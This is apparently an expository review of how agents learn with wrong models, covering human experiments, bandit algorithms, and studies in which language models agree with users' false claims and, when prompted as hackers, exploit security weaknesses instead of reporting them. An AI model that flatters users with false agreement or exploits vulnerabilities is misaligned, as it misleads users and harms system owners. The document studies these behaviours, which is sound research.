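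The men's feedback contained evidence against their self-image. The man in the example expects his payoff to rise by 1.15 when he moves from 0 to −3, but it falls by 1.15, and the random error, which was never larger than 0.18, is too small to explain the difference. The agent in the theory cannot use this evidence because it is certain of its ability. The men were free to consider any rank and so could have used it, but most remained overconfident. A strong prior or a reluctance to think badly of themselves describes them better than a model class that excludes the truth.

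A second group of 155 men did the same task with payoffs that depended on a stranger's rank. Those who overestimated the stranger made final guesses that were 1.1 closer to the hidden number, and 27 per cent of them ended with a correct estimate of the rank. This suggests that part of the certainty assumed in the theory comes from a wish to think well of oneself. Both groups were young men at one university. Four guesses per round allow only a short test, although the predicted fourth guess was already close to the predicted resting point.

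FernUni's *the evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes similar evidence from a dissertation experiment. In a simulated labour market, overconfident participants blamed poor results on low returns to effort and worked less. Another experiment, which used deliberately mismarked tests, did not support the mechanism. Overconfident subjects formed lower opinions of the marker's accuracy, as predicted, but there was no evidence that the way they learned was the cause.

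People can also reach the right answer without learning as the theory assumes. Bao, Dai and Duffy (2023), in *Least Squares Learning*, gave subjects the correct form of the equation for a price and let them adjust its unknown parameters over 50 periods. The price forecasts of 93 per cent of subjects converged to the equilibrium in which forecasts are right. But only 20 per cent adjusted the parameters in a way that resembled least squares, the standard statistical method, so the final forecasts alone would not have shown how subjects learned.

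### Language models that try too few options

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Gemma2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on problems in which the right model of the environment is simple and the main difficulty is collecting data. In each problem, the language model chose repeatedly among several coloured buttons with unknown average rewards. The prompt listed its earlier choices and rewards, and each run lasted 50 steps.

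With ten buttons, the smallest model tried an average of four and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models tried few new buttons after the first ten steps. If a model stopped looking regardless of what it had found, trying 6.5 of the ten buttons would mean missing the best one in about 35 per cent of problems. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, they tried only a quarter of the buttons. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried 45 per cent, but Schmied and colleagues note that 50 steps are too few for a fair test with that many.

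Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the models' behaviour. In a separate test, the largest model had to apply UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each action's average reward, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. Even when it did, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper gives both 58 and 64 per cent for how often this happened). This choice differs from UCB's only while some button remains untried, so the model was failing to try new buttons even after working out that it should.

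To test whether missing data were the main cause, Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start. This improved performance more than any other change they tested, and the largest model then did almost as well as UCB. A wrong model class would probably have kept causing errors after the forced trials, as it did for the shop with the 54 per cent banner.

The smallest model had another fault that can look like lock-in. When the prompt repeated one action many times, the model chose it up to 96 per cent of the time, even if that action earned poor rewards. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time. This copying can occur without a wrong belief about rewards or a decision to stop exploring.

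Training can change these behaviours. After 30,000 updates that rewarded good choices, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Gemma2 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the agents in use at the end of 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to how much current agents explore. The comparison with and without forced trials is more useful, because researchers can repeat it with any agent.

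### Language models rewarded for agreeing

Xu and colleagues looked for the effects of a wrong model of the environment in six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. At each step, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model had to either agree with the user or correct them. It then received a score of 1 or 0. The researchers varied the probability of reward for each of the two actions over a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point.

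The models' weights never changed. Each model's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its score and the results of its last ten choices. The experiment therefore tests learning within a conversation, although the paper's theory concerns training on human feedback. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing work that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference.

Xu and colleagues compared the last ten steps of each run with the two-action model described earlier, in which the agent assumes that the two chances of success sum to 1. When only correcting succeeded more than half the time, the language models almost never agreed with the false claim. When only agreeing did, they almost always agreed. When both chances were high, the results varied widely, and the researchers report that the language models often became locked in to agreeing. When both were low, the language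 models switched between the actions most often. The general pattern appeared in all six language models and matches the theory's four regions.

But much of it would also appear without a wrong model. When only one action usually succeeds, any competent learner chooses it. The wide variation when both chances are high is also weak evidence, because the published plots pool all the grid points in that region. An agent that knew both chances would agree at about half of those points and correct the user at the other half. Evidence of lock-in would have to come from points where correcting is better but the agent still ends up agreeing in some runs.

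Even such runs would not show that an agent has a wrong model, because a short memory and too little exploration can have the same effect. Suppose an agent estimates the two chances separately, starts each estimate at one half, never explores and remembers only its last ten results. After agreeing ten times in a row, it remembers nothing about correcting, so its estimate for correcting is back at one half. It keeps agreeing if more than five of the ten succeeded and switches if fewer than five did. An agent that assumes the chances sum to 1 would do the same with those ten results. Both agents can get stuck on one action when both chances are high and switch often when both are low.

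The short memory also prevents a direct test of the theory's long-run predictions. The paper relies on a theorem of Esponda and Pouzo about actions that an agent takes infinitely often while its beliefs concentrate, but beliefs based on only ten results never concentrate. Suppose agreeing succeeds 60 per cent of the time and correcting 90 per cent. Four or fewer of ten agreements then succeed with probability 0.17, so even the agent with the wrong model would sooner or later try correcting. Once it remembers only corrections, the probability that four or fewer of the ten succeeded is about 1 in 7,000, so it would rarely go back to agreeing. Always agreeing is therefore an equilibrium for this agent if it remembers everything, but is only temporary if it remembers ten results.

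The experiment also did not observe the language models' actual model class. Xu and colleagues argue that training gives language models a prior that conflates user satisfaction with agreement. That may be true, but enough data can overcome a prior in favour of agreeing, whereas it cannot overcome a model class that excludes the possibility that both actions succeed often.

An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model a longer history instead of letting it generate one. The table shows the next choice that each explanation predicts for two histories of 100 results.

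| Supplied history | Separate estimates | Chances assumed to sum to 1 | Copying the commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing succeeded 54 times in 90, correcting 9 in 10 | Correct | Agree | Agree |
| Agreeing succeeded 27 times in 90, correcting 1 in 10 | Agree | Correct | Agree |

In the first history, an agent that assumes the chances sum to 1 adds the 54 times agreeing succeeded to the one time correcting failed, and estimates a 55 per cent chance that agreeing will succeed. In the second, it adds 27 and 9 and estimates 36 per cent. The test would also need versions with neutral names for the actions, since a model may have learned from other texts that correcting a false claim is right. Asking the model to forecast both chances would be another check, but its forecasts might not determine its choices, just as Gemma2's calculations often did not determine its choices.

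### Beliefs set by a prompt

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the same six models a choice between reporting a security weakness and exploiting it. The reward for reporting was always 10. The reward for exploiting was 100 if it went undetected and −100 if security caught the model, so exploiting was the better choice only when the risk of detection was below 0.45. The true risk ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each combination of model, risk and prompt had ten runs, and each run again lasted 50 steps with a memory of ten.

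The system prompts were meant to give the models different beliefs about the risk of detection. One described the model as a hacker who put the risk below 10 per cent, and another as a cautious researcher who put it above 90 per cent. A third told the model to estimate the risk from the frequency of detection in its history, but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. The "hackers" exploited the weakness nearly every time, even as the true risk approached 100 per cent, while the "researchers" almost never did, even when the risk was zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs can make it safe or unsafe whatever the actual risk, and they propose designing agents that cannot hold dangerous beliefs.

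The results match the theory's predictions for agents with such beliefs. If the highest risk an agent can imagine is 10 per cent, constant detection raises its estimate only to 10 per cent, and the agent still expects an average payoff of 80 from exploiting. But the hacker prompt also included the instruction "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that kept exploiting after failing all ten times may have been following this instruction without estimating any risk. The researcher prompt added that safety was the model's highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its belief. The experiment therefore shows that a system prompt can override feedback, but not that the models learned within a restricted set of beliefs.

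The third prompt left more room for learning. Models given this prompt exploited less as the risk rose, but often still exploited at risks above 0.45, where always reporting is the only equilibrium. Xu and colleagues count this as support because the theory cannot rule out exploiting at those risks. However, the theory cannot rule out either action there, so any rate of exploiting would be compatible with it.

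The short memory is a simpler explanation. After ten reports in a row, the history contains no attempts to exploit, so the model has no frequency to use and may try again. A short memory and bad luck can also make the model too cautious. At a true risk of 0.3, exploiting yields 40 on average, but a model whose only remembered attempt failed would estimate the risk at 60 per cent and report instead. Since 0.3 lies within the permitted range, this mistake would come from too little data, not a wrong model class.

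Changing the payoffs while keeping the prompt the same would help to distinguish belief from obedience. Suppose the prompt gives the risk as exactly 8 per cent and does not mention updating. Exploiting then has an expected payoff of 84, so a model that acts on this belief should switch to reporting if the reward for reporting rises from 10 to 90. A model that is only playing a hacker might continue to exploit. To test whether a model learns, the experimenter could state the 8 per cent as an initial estimate and show the model a long record of failures. If the model then raised its estimate and changed its behaviour, the prompt would have set a prior that the model can revise using data. If its estimate stayed low even when the prompt asked it to learn from the record, that would be better evidence of a restricted model class.

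## Noticing that the model is wrong

An experimenter can change the rewards or supply an invented history, but an agent at work, or a person overseeing it, usually has only the record that the agent's own behaviour produced. In the two-action model, the agent that always plays S correctly predicts its success rate of 60 per cent and is wrong only about H. Its record contains no data on H, so no test on that record can find the error, however long the record is.

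### What a little variety adds

If something makes the agent play H in one round out of ten, its best fit still gives H only a 45 per cent chance of success, instead of the true 90. After 100 rounds, a typical record has 54 successes in 90 tries of S and 9 in 10 tries of H. If H really succeeded 45 per cent of the time, the probability of 9 or more successes in 10 tries would be 10 × 0.45⁹ × 0.55 + 0.45¹⁰ = 0.0045, so ten tries are enough to cast serious doubt on the model.

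The agent itself does not react. The only model in its class that predicts 90 per cent for H is θ = 0.1, which also predicts 10 per cent for S. This record favours θ = 0.55 over θ = 0.1 by about 10²⁷ to 1, so the agent becomes more confident in 0.55. Its calculation never tests whether 0.55 is itself plausible.

One can test that with a *predictive check*, which compares some feature of the record with what the model predicts for it. One has to choose a feature because a low probability for the whole record doesn't show that the model is wrong. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) points out that every particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely unlikely if the coin is fair, but only some sequences, such as 1,000 heads, suggest another explanation.

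Whether a check detects the model's error can depend on which feature it tests. The agent's model predicts that S succeeds or H fails in 55 per cent of rounds. This happened in 54 + 1 = 55 of the 100 rounds, so a check on that total would find a perfect fit. A check on S alone would find 54 successes where the model predicts 49.5, a difference well within chance. The error is obvious only in a separate check on H.

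Repeating a check makes it more likely to catch an error but also more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose an overseer looks at each batch of ten tries of H and raises an alarm at 9 or more successes. The overseer detects the error with probability 0.74 after one batch and 0.98 after three. But if the model were right that H succeeds 45 per cent of the time, there would be a 36 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 batches. An alarm also doesn't show which model to use instead.

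### An agent that tests its own model

Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study an agent that suspects all its models are wrong. The agent uses one model at a time and keeps it as long as it passes a statistical test, which measures how strongly recent forecast errors push the model's estimates away from their current values. If the model fails, the agent picks another at random, usually favouring those with better past forecasts.

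The main example is a central bank that wants low inflation and low unemployment. In fact, only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, so raising the inflation target doesn't help and the best target is zero. In the bank's first model, unemployment falls in a straight line as inflation rises, whether or not the inflation is expected. Unexpected inflation does reduce unemployment, so this model fits the bank's data, and the bank settles on a target of 5 per cent. In a second model, there is no trade-off, and the best target is zero.

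The bank gives recent data more weight, so its estimates never stop moving. Occasionally a run of shocks makes the trade-off look weak, and the bank lowers its target. The new data make the trade-off look weaker still, and inflation falls quickly to zero. A bank that never tests the first model then slowly rediscovers the trade-off, and inflation returns to 5 per cent. A bank that tests its models rejects the first one because of the sudden change, switches to the second and, in the simulation, stays with it.

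These rejections are technically false alarms. Once the bank has used either model for a while, its policy produces data that the model can fit, so the model fails only after an unusual run of shocks. The model with the rarest false alarms survives. When each new observation has a weight of 0.01, Cho and Kasa's approximation gives an average of 105 periods between failures for the first model and about 300,000 for the second. If the bank chose between the two with equal probability after each failure, it would use the second more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The first model failed less often in the simulations than the formula implies, but the difference between the two models is too large for this to matter much.

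Averaging the models by Bayes' rule gave a worse result. The bank started with even odds on the two models but became convinced of the trade-off, because the second model leaves out the effect of surprises and eventually forecasts less accurately.

But testing can also favour the worse model. In another example, the bank chooses between two versions of the trade-off, one that explains unemployment by inflation and one that explains inflation by unemployment. The second version overstates how much unemployment would rise if the bank lowered inflation. If the two kinds of shock are equally large, the bank sets an inflation target of 10 per cent under this version instead of 5, with the same average unemployment. Yet the second version fails the test much less often. Unemployment varies more than inflation in the bank's data, so the bank can estimate this version's slope more precisely and the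 estimate fluctuates less. A long run of passed tests is therefore evidence that a model fits the data from its own policy, but only weak evidence that the policy is good.

### Comparing the model with a rival

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes an agent that acts on one model while keeping a rival in reserve. The agent computes a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the whole record under the rival divided by its probability under the current model. Each probability is an average over the model's parameters, weighted by the prior. The agent switches to the rival when the ratio exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1 because people are reluctant to change models. It never chooses an action to find out which model is better.

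For the agent that assumes the two chances of success sum to 1, a natural rival model estimates them separately. If both models start with uniform priors, the ratio is about 36 after the 100 rounds described above. An agent with a threshold of 20 would switch to the rival, estimate 60 per cent for S and 83 per cent for H, and start playing H. If it had played only S, both models would have given every possible record the same probability, so the ratio would have stayed at 1.

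The threshold also limits false alarms, even if the agent checks after every round. If the agent's current model and prior describe the environment correctly, the ratio is a martingale, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 1/20.

The same bound protects some wrong models. Ba proves that, with a suitable prior, a model has a chance of surviving against any rival, including the true model, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent can settle permanently. Near that equilibrium the model predicts the data almost as well as the true model does, so a rival can overtake it only by luck. Ba uses this to explain why extreme pessimism about the stock market can outlast extreme optimism. A pessimist holds only the safe asset and sees exactly the return they expected, while an optimist invests and learns how the market performs.

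Another of Ba's examples is a version of the overconfident agent, a worker whose effort can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Output is again (effort + ability) × return, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the worker's payoff is output minus half the square of effort. True ability is 1 and the true return is 2, so the best effort is 2, with an average payoff of 4. The worker is certain that their ability is 3 and thinks the return is 1, 2 or 3. At an effort of 1, they expect an average output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4 if the return is 1, which matches the true average of (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. An effort of 1 is also optimal if the return is 1, so the worker keeps choosing it and gets an average payoff of 3.5. If a colleague now suggests the correct model, that model also predicts an average output of 4 at this effort.

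The worker's prior then matters. Suppose all the data come from an effort of 1, and the worker initially gave probability p to a return of 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of the exact truth approaches 1/p. With a threshold of 10, a worker who started at p = 0.05 will switch, since the ratio approaches 20, but for one who started at p = 0.5 it approaches only 2. Ba shows that a model can withstand every rival only if its prior gives a probability of at least 1/α to the parameters that support such equilibria. Time spent at other efforts also counts against the worker's model. At an effort of 2, the model predicts an output of 5 when the true average is 6, and the ratio typically grows by a factor of about 1.6 per period. Ba concludes that someone who wants to change an agent's mind should propose the alternative early.

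A rival model's prior also matters. If a correct rival spreads its prior evenly over a thousand parameter values, only one of which fits the data, it starts at a thousandfold disadvantage. Only data that contradict the current model can offset this, and there are none at a self-confirming equilibrium. In line with this, the abstract of a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, reports that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

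A second source of data can reveal an error that the first does not. In a variant of the example, the worker has a teammate and also receives performance reviews that depend only on the worker's own ability. The worker, who now believes this ability is 2, expects an average review of 4 but gets 1, so no self-confirming equilibrium exists. Even then, the worker may not find a better model, because comparing models reveals an error only if at least one alternative drops the assumption that causes it. Suppose the worker considers only small changes that keep their own ability at least as high as the teammate's, when the teammate's is really three times as high. Lowering the estimate of their own ability would fit the reviews better, but they would also have to lower their estimate of the teammate's. That would fit the team's output worse, and no permitted change improves the overall fit.

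An agent that considers many rival models can abandon a correct one. Suppose twelve outcomes are equally likely and the agent's model is correct, but it also considers twelve rivals, each of which predicts a different outcome with near certainty. Whatever happens first, one rival will have given it at least roughly 11 times the probability that the true model did, so an agent with a threshold of 10 will switch to that rival. In Ba's version, the new model leads the agent to take a suboptimal action under which all the models make the same predictions, so it never switches back. Ba's conditions for a model to survive every rival hold again if the threshold is higher than the number of rivals.

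### Data that the agent ignores

The agents so far have used their whole record, but many people do not, and neither do programs that store only summaries. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that people can see all the relevant data, including the results of actions they did not take, but attend only to data that are useful under their own model.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' main example is a patient who buys a cold medicine. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly, with or without the medicine. The patient is certain that only 20 per cent clear up quickly without it, but is unsure how well it works. The patient therefore tracks recoveries with the medicine, finds a rate of 50 per cent, and concludes that it adds 30 percentage points. Recoveries without the medicine would expose the mistake, but the patient sees no reason to count them. The researchers call such an error *attentionally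 stable*, meaning that the data the person notices never become overwhelmingly less likely under the wrong model than under the right one.

The two-action agent can lose its evidence in the same way. Under its own model, the only number it needs from the 100 rounds is how many times S succeeded or H failed, which is 55. If it stores only that number, neither the agent nor an overseer who reads its summary can recover the fact that H succeeded in 9 of 10 tries. An overseer should therefore keep the full record of actions and outcomes, including the parts that don't affect the agent's decisions.

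Being less sure can help. A patient who was uncertain about recovery without the medicine would have to count those cases too, and would discover the truth. This agrees with the experiment in which students who did not know the two figures came closer to the right answer. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give being less sure as a reason outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss. They also show that a large error can be harder to discover than a small one. Someone who slightly underestimates a factor may find a decision close enough that the factor is worth measuring carefully, while someone who greatly underestimates it never bothers to measure it.

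The theory exaggerates how much people ignore, as its authors acknowledge, because a strange enough event attracts attention whatever one believes. It is more convincing for patterns that are visible only in statistics. In one of their examples, a bagel seller's profits would soon have revealed a wrong forecast of sales at the current price, but not a wrong belief about sales at other prices. The economist Steven Levitt found the seller's pricing mistake in the same data the seller had. Handing the analysis to an algorithm might not have helped, because someone who asks it only questions that seem relevant under their own model may never learn that these are the wrong questions.

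### When the better-fitting model loses

Models can also spread or disappear depending on how well their users do. Esponda and Pouzo describe research on which wrong models persist as an emerging field and refer to a 2025 survey by Bohren and Hauser. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a large population in which each generation inherits its models, fits them to the previous generation's data and then acts. Models whose users earn more become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani examine what happens when a few agents adopt a broader class of models that explains the data better.

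In one example, a worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5 at a cost of 0, 0.5 or 1.38, and income equals effort plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The tax rate is 1/6 on income up to 5.33 and 11/12 on anything above that. Most workers make the familiar mistake of treating tax as proportional to income, and choose an effort of 5. A few allow the tax to curve upwards. Their data come from incomes around 5, near the point where the rate jumps, so they infer a steep curve everywhere and choose an effort of 3. The average payoffs, which follow from the tax schedule, are:

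| Effort | Who chooses it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Workers with the curved model | 2.50 |
| 4 | Nobody | 2.80 |
| 5 | Workers with the proportional model | 2.60 |

The curved model fits better and recommends a change in the right direction, but its users overshoot. They earn less than users of the cruder model, so the curved model dies out and the cruder one persists. Ba's agent, which switches models according to fit, could adopt the curved model and end up worse off. For the central bank with two versions of the trade-off, the conflict goes the other way, since selection by payoff would favour the version that the statistical test rejects more often.

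Slightly relaxing a model's limits can help or harm the agents who do it, even in the same environment. Suppose a population of sellers like Nyarko's can charge 2 or 10. If they rule out demand slopes above 2.5 and intercepts above 32, in equilibrium they charge 2 only a quarter of the time and earn 32 on average. A few sellers who allow slightly steeper slopes conclude that 2 is the better price and earn 68, so their model spreads. But if the population allows slopes from 3 to 10/3 and intercepts from 33 to 40, in one equilibrium the sellers use the earlier mix, charging 10 one time in 36, and earn 66.7 on average. Sellers who then relax both upper limits slightly mainly raise their estimate of the intercept, which makes 10 look better to them. They earn 20, and their model disappears.

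Selection by payoff misses the same errors as the statistical tests. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every such change of model, because no broader class of models can explain its data any better. When agents play against each other, even a correct model can lose to a wrong one, because a wrong belief can change how opponents behave in ways that benefit the agent who holds it. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies this case. For example, a firm that overestimates demand may produce so much that its competitor cuts back.

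A better model is more likely to spread when the existing data cover more actions. Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that people who share a wrong model but have different preferences will act differently, so someone who tries a broader model can fit it to the results of several actions and is less likely to overshoot. They infer that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep its wrong beliefs.

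## Adding exploration

An agent can replace a wrong model more easily when it has seen the results of several actions, but if it always takes the action it thinks best, it may never see them. An agent that explores gets these results but gives up some payoff. How much exploration helps depends on whether the model class contains the true model and whether the agent can recover from a bad trial.

### Trials that thin out but never stop

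In an earlier example, one arm gave an average reward of 0.5 and a second gave an average of either 0.8 or 0.2, with noise of standard deviation 1. A greedy agent permanently abandoned a good second arm with probability about 0.64. The simplest remedy is to force the agent to try the second arm from time to time. As long as these trials never end, their average reward converges to the arm's true mean, so bad luck cannot mislead the agent permanently.

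An agent that keeps trying a bad arm in one round out of ten loses an average of 0.03 per round forever, so the trials have to become rarer without ever stopping. If it tries the arm with probability 1/t in round t, it makes about 14 trials in the first million rounds, and the number keeps growing. With probability 1/t², it averages fewer than two trials in total, so it can still lock in.

To find a safe rate of exploration, suppose the agent judges the second arm only by its forced trials. After n trials, the probability that a good arm's average is below 0.5 is less than e^(−0.045n). If n is about 22 times the natural logarithm of t, this probability is below 1/t, so the expected loss from choosing the wrong arm in round t is less than 0.3/t. Over a million rounds, the total expected loss from the trials and the wrong choices is less than 100, compared with 300,000 for an agent that has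 locked in on the wrong arm.

A sparser schedule is riskier. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy that pulls the worse of two arms only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and also has logarithmic regret. In that example, one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives 1, so one trial of each is enough to tell them apart. In the noisy problem, this schedule gives 20 trials in a million rounds, and a good arm still has a 9 per cent chance of looking bad after those trials.

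The factor of 22 depends on the gap of 0.3 between the arms, which the agent may not know. *Optimism* doesn't require knowing the gap. An optimistic agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and takes the arm with the highest total. A common bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. An arm's bonus grows slowly while the agent isn't trying it, so the agent eventually returns to it. An arm that looks 0.3 worse than a known one gets about 2 ln t / 0.3², or 22 ln t, trials, and one that looks 0.6 worse gets a quarter as many. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) explains that the agent wastes trials if the bonus is too large and may never try the best action if it is too small.

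*Thompson sampling* explores by drawing one model at random from the posterior and taking the action that is best under it. The shop's software dropped its new banner after one miss. With Thompson sampling, it would show the banner to the next visitor with probability 2/9, the posterior probability of "good". If the banner is good, this probability does not converge to zero, so the trials continue until the clicks bring it close to one. If the banner is poor, each trial tends to make the next one less likely, and the software shows it to roughly 24 of the first million visitors, losing about five clicks.

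### Thompson sampling in general environments

Leike and colleagues extend this to any countable class of environments that contains the true one, including the class of all computable environments. Their agent draws a model, follows the best policy for it until most of the agent's discounted future has passed, then draws again. They prove that the agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the best available value and the value of its policy goes to zero. So even the dogmatic prior that can trap AIXI cannot trap this agent forever, although the theorem doesn't bound how long the agent can stay trapped.

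Optimality in mean allows mistakes to continue as long as they become rare. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1/2 per step by staying put, and earns nothing from a detour unless a reward has become available at its end. The agent can never rule out that one has appeared since its last visit, so it makes the detour infinitely often. Each time, it would do better to turn back after the first step, but it keeps following the model it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of its policy at that point is at least 0.045 below the best available. The agent therefore fails the strong standard, which Inq meets when the horizon is bounded.

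Low regret requires a further assumption, which Leike and colleagues call *recoverability*. Even if an agent has behaved as badly as possible up to step t, it must be able to regain nearly all the lost value by switching to the best policy, and the shortfall must vanish as t grows. If the discount function also meets some mild conditions, regret grows more slowly than time. With a fixed discount factor, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery, so the agent usually has to look further ahead over time.

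Exploring can also lose far more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 101 arms. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always pulls the first arm gets 1 less than it would by always pulling the best arm. An agent that uses Thompson sampling, and starts out considering each of the other 100 arms equally likely to be the best, tries about 50 arms that give 0 before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

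Simple random trials may not be enough outside bandit problems. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that trials with probability 1/t can miss features of an environment that appear only at exponentially rare times.

### When more trials leave the choice unchanged

An agent with a wrong model class can explore forever and still prefer the worse action. The agent that assumes the success chances of S and H sum to 1, when they are really 0.6 and 0.9, still estimates 0.55 for S if it tries H in 10 per cent of rounds. It comes to prefer H only if it plays H in more than 20 per cent of rounds. Xu and colleagues give this threshold as (p_S − 0.5)/(p_S + p_H − 1) when both chances are above one half. If S succeeded 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, the agent would have to play H in 43 per cent of rounds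 before it preferred H.

Reducing exploration over time therefore does not solve the problem here. If the agent starts with S and explores 10 per cent of the time at first, then less and less, H's share of the record goes to zero and the estimate returns to 0.6. Trying H many times in a row can work, but the later the agent starts, the more trials it needs. After 1,000 rounds of S, slightly more than 250 consecutive rounds of H would typically bring the estimate below 0.5, and the agent would then continue with H by choice. After 10,000 rounds of S, it would take more than 2,500.

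Thompson sampling helps only a little. Suppose the agent considers only two values possible for S's chance of success, 0.3 and 0.7, and starts at even odds. A greedy agent that tosses a coin when indifferent ends up playing S forever with a probability of 17 per cent, and Thompson sampling reduces this to 11 per cent. If the agent starts with odds of 12.7 to 1 in favour of 0.7, the probability is 75 per cent for the greedy agent and 60 per cent with Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling explores less as the agent becomes more certain, and in this problem the data from each action make the agent more certain of the model under which that action is best.

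*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* classifies how Thompson sampling behaves when the agent considers two models, both wrong, that recommend different actions. If the data from each action favour the model that recommends it, the agent settles on one of the models at random, as above. If the data from both actions favour the same model, the agent settles on that model, which may recommend the worse action. If the data from each action favour the model that recommends the other action, the agent never settles. For example, suppose S succeeds 20 per cent of the time and H 40 per cent, and the agent considers only 20 and 80 per cent possible for S. Its belief then fluctuates forever, and it plays S in a quarter of rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium. This loses 0.05 per round on average compared with always playing H.

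### Bounds on the loss that remains

When a model is only slightly wrong, one can limit the damage. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study an agent that describes each of k actions by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the average reward is a linear function of them. In fact, the best linear function can be wrong by up to ε for any action. Their algorithm repeatedly tries a set of actions whose features determine the linear function as precisely as possible, then eliminates actions that look clearly worse. Its regret after n rounds is at most a constant times

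√(dn ln(nk)) + εn√d ln n

The first term comes from noise, and its average per round goes to zero. The second comes from the wrong model and remains however long the agent explores. The result assumes that average rewards differ by at most 1, the noise has thin tails, and the error is at most ε for every action.

Without noise, an agent whose model has 16 features and an error of at most 0.01 can find an action within about 0.13 of the best by trying about 80 actions, even if there are a million. But reducing the loss to the size of the model's error may require trying a large share of the actions. If each of a million actions has about 11,000 features, there is a problem in which one action has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and some linear function is still within 0.1 of every reward. A failed trial then gives almost no information about where the good action is, so finding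 it takes about 500,000 trials on average.

The agent that chooses between S and H shows why a small error matters. Its model has a single parameter, and even the best value of that parameter is wrong by 0.25 for both actions. The bound therefore allows a loss on the order of 0.25 per round, so it does not rule out always playing S, which loses 0.3.

Recent work refines this result but does not remove the loss in general. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) achieves regret that grows more slowly than time, but requires the model's error for each action to be at most a small fraction of that action's shortfall from the best. So the model must be exactly right about the best action, though it can be wrong about poor ones. The model of S and H fails this condition. To be right about H, it would have to give S a 10 per cent chance of success, which is an error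 of 0.5, while S falls short of H by only 0.3. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues to problems where the available actions change over time, and finds that knowing ε saves only a logarithmic factor.

Knowing ε matters more if the agent has to prove which actions are nearly the best. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that without an upper bound on the model's error, assuming a roughly linear model is effectively no better than having no model. An agent that doesn't know how wrong its model is can still keep its average loss small, but it can't use the model to prove that it has found the best actions.

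A wrong prior is a different problem from a wrong model class, and bounds exist for it too. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider environments drawn from a prior P while the agent uses Thompson sampling with another prior P′. Over H rounds, the agent's expected total reward differs from what it would earn with the right prior by at most

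2H² × TV(P, P′) × B

Here B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions, and TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any event. The bound contains the square of H because the chance that the wrong prior changes the agent's actions and the most reward the agent can lose from such a change both grow in proportion to H. With a distance of 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 for ten rounds. For 50 rounds it is 50, the most the agent could lose anyway. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound is nearly as good as possible in the worst case, when there are many more actions than rounds.

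The proof requires that a small change in belief only slightly changes the probability of each action. This holds for Thompson sampling but not for a greedy agent, which may switch actions completely. The bound is also uninformative if P′ excludes every environment that P can produce, since the distance is then 1.

Choosing a suitable prior is hard when the model is a neural network. *Priors Matter* reports that the usual Gaussian prior on a network's weights fits trained networks poorly, and that a Laplace prior, which allows more extreme weights, improves performance. Making the posterior artificially more certain also improves performance, even though it reduces exploration. This suggests that the original posterior was a poor guide to what was worth exploring.

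### Two doors

So far, a bad trial has lost the agent a limited amount of reward. In a *trap*, the loss is permanent. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor where it gets a reward of 0.7 per round. One of two doors leads to a room where it would get 1 per round forever, and the other destroys the agent, so it gets 0 from then on. Nothing in the corridor shows which door is which.

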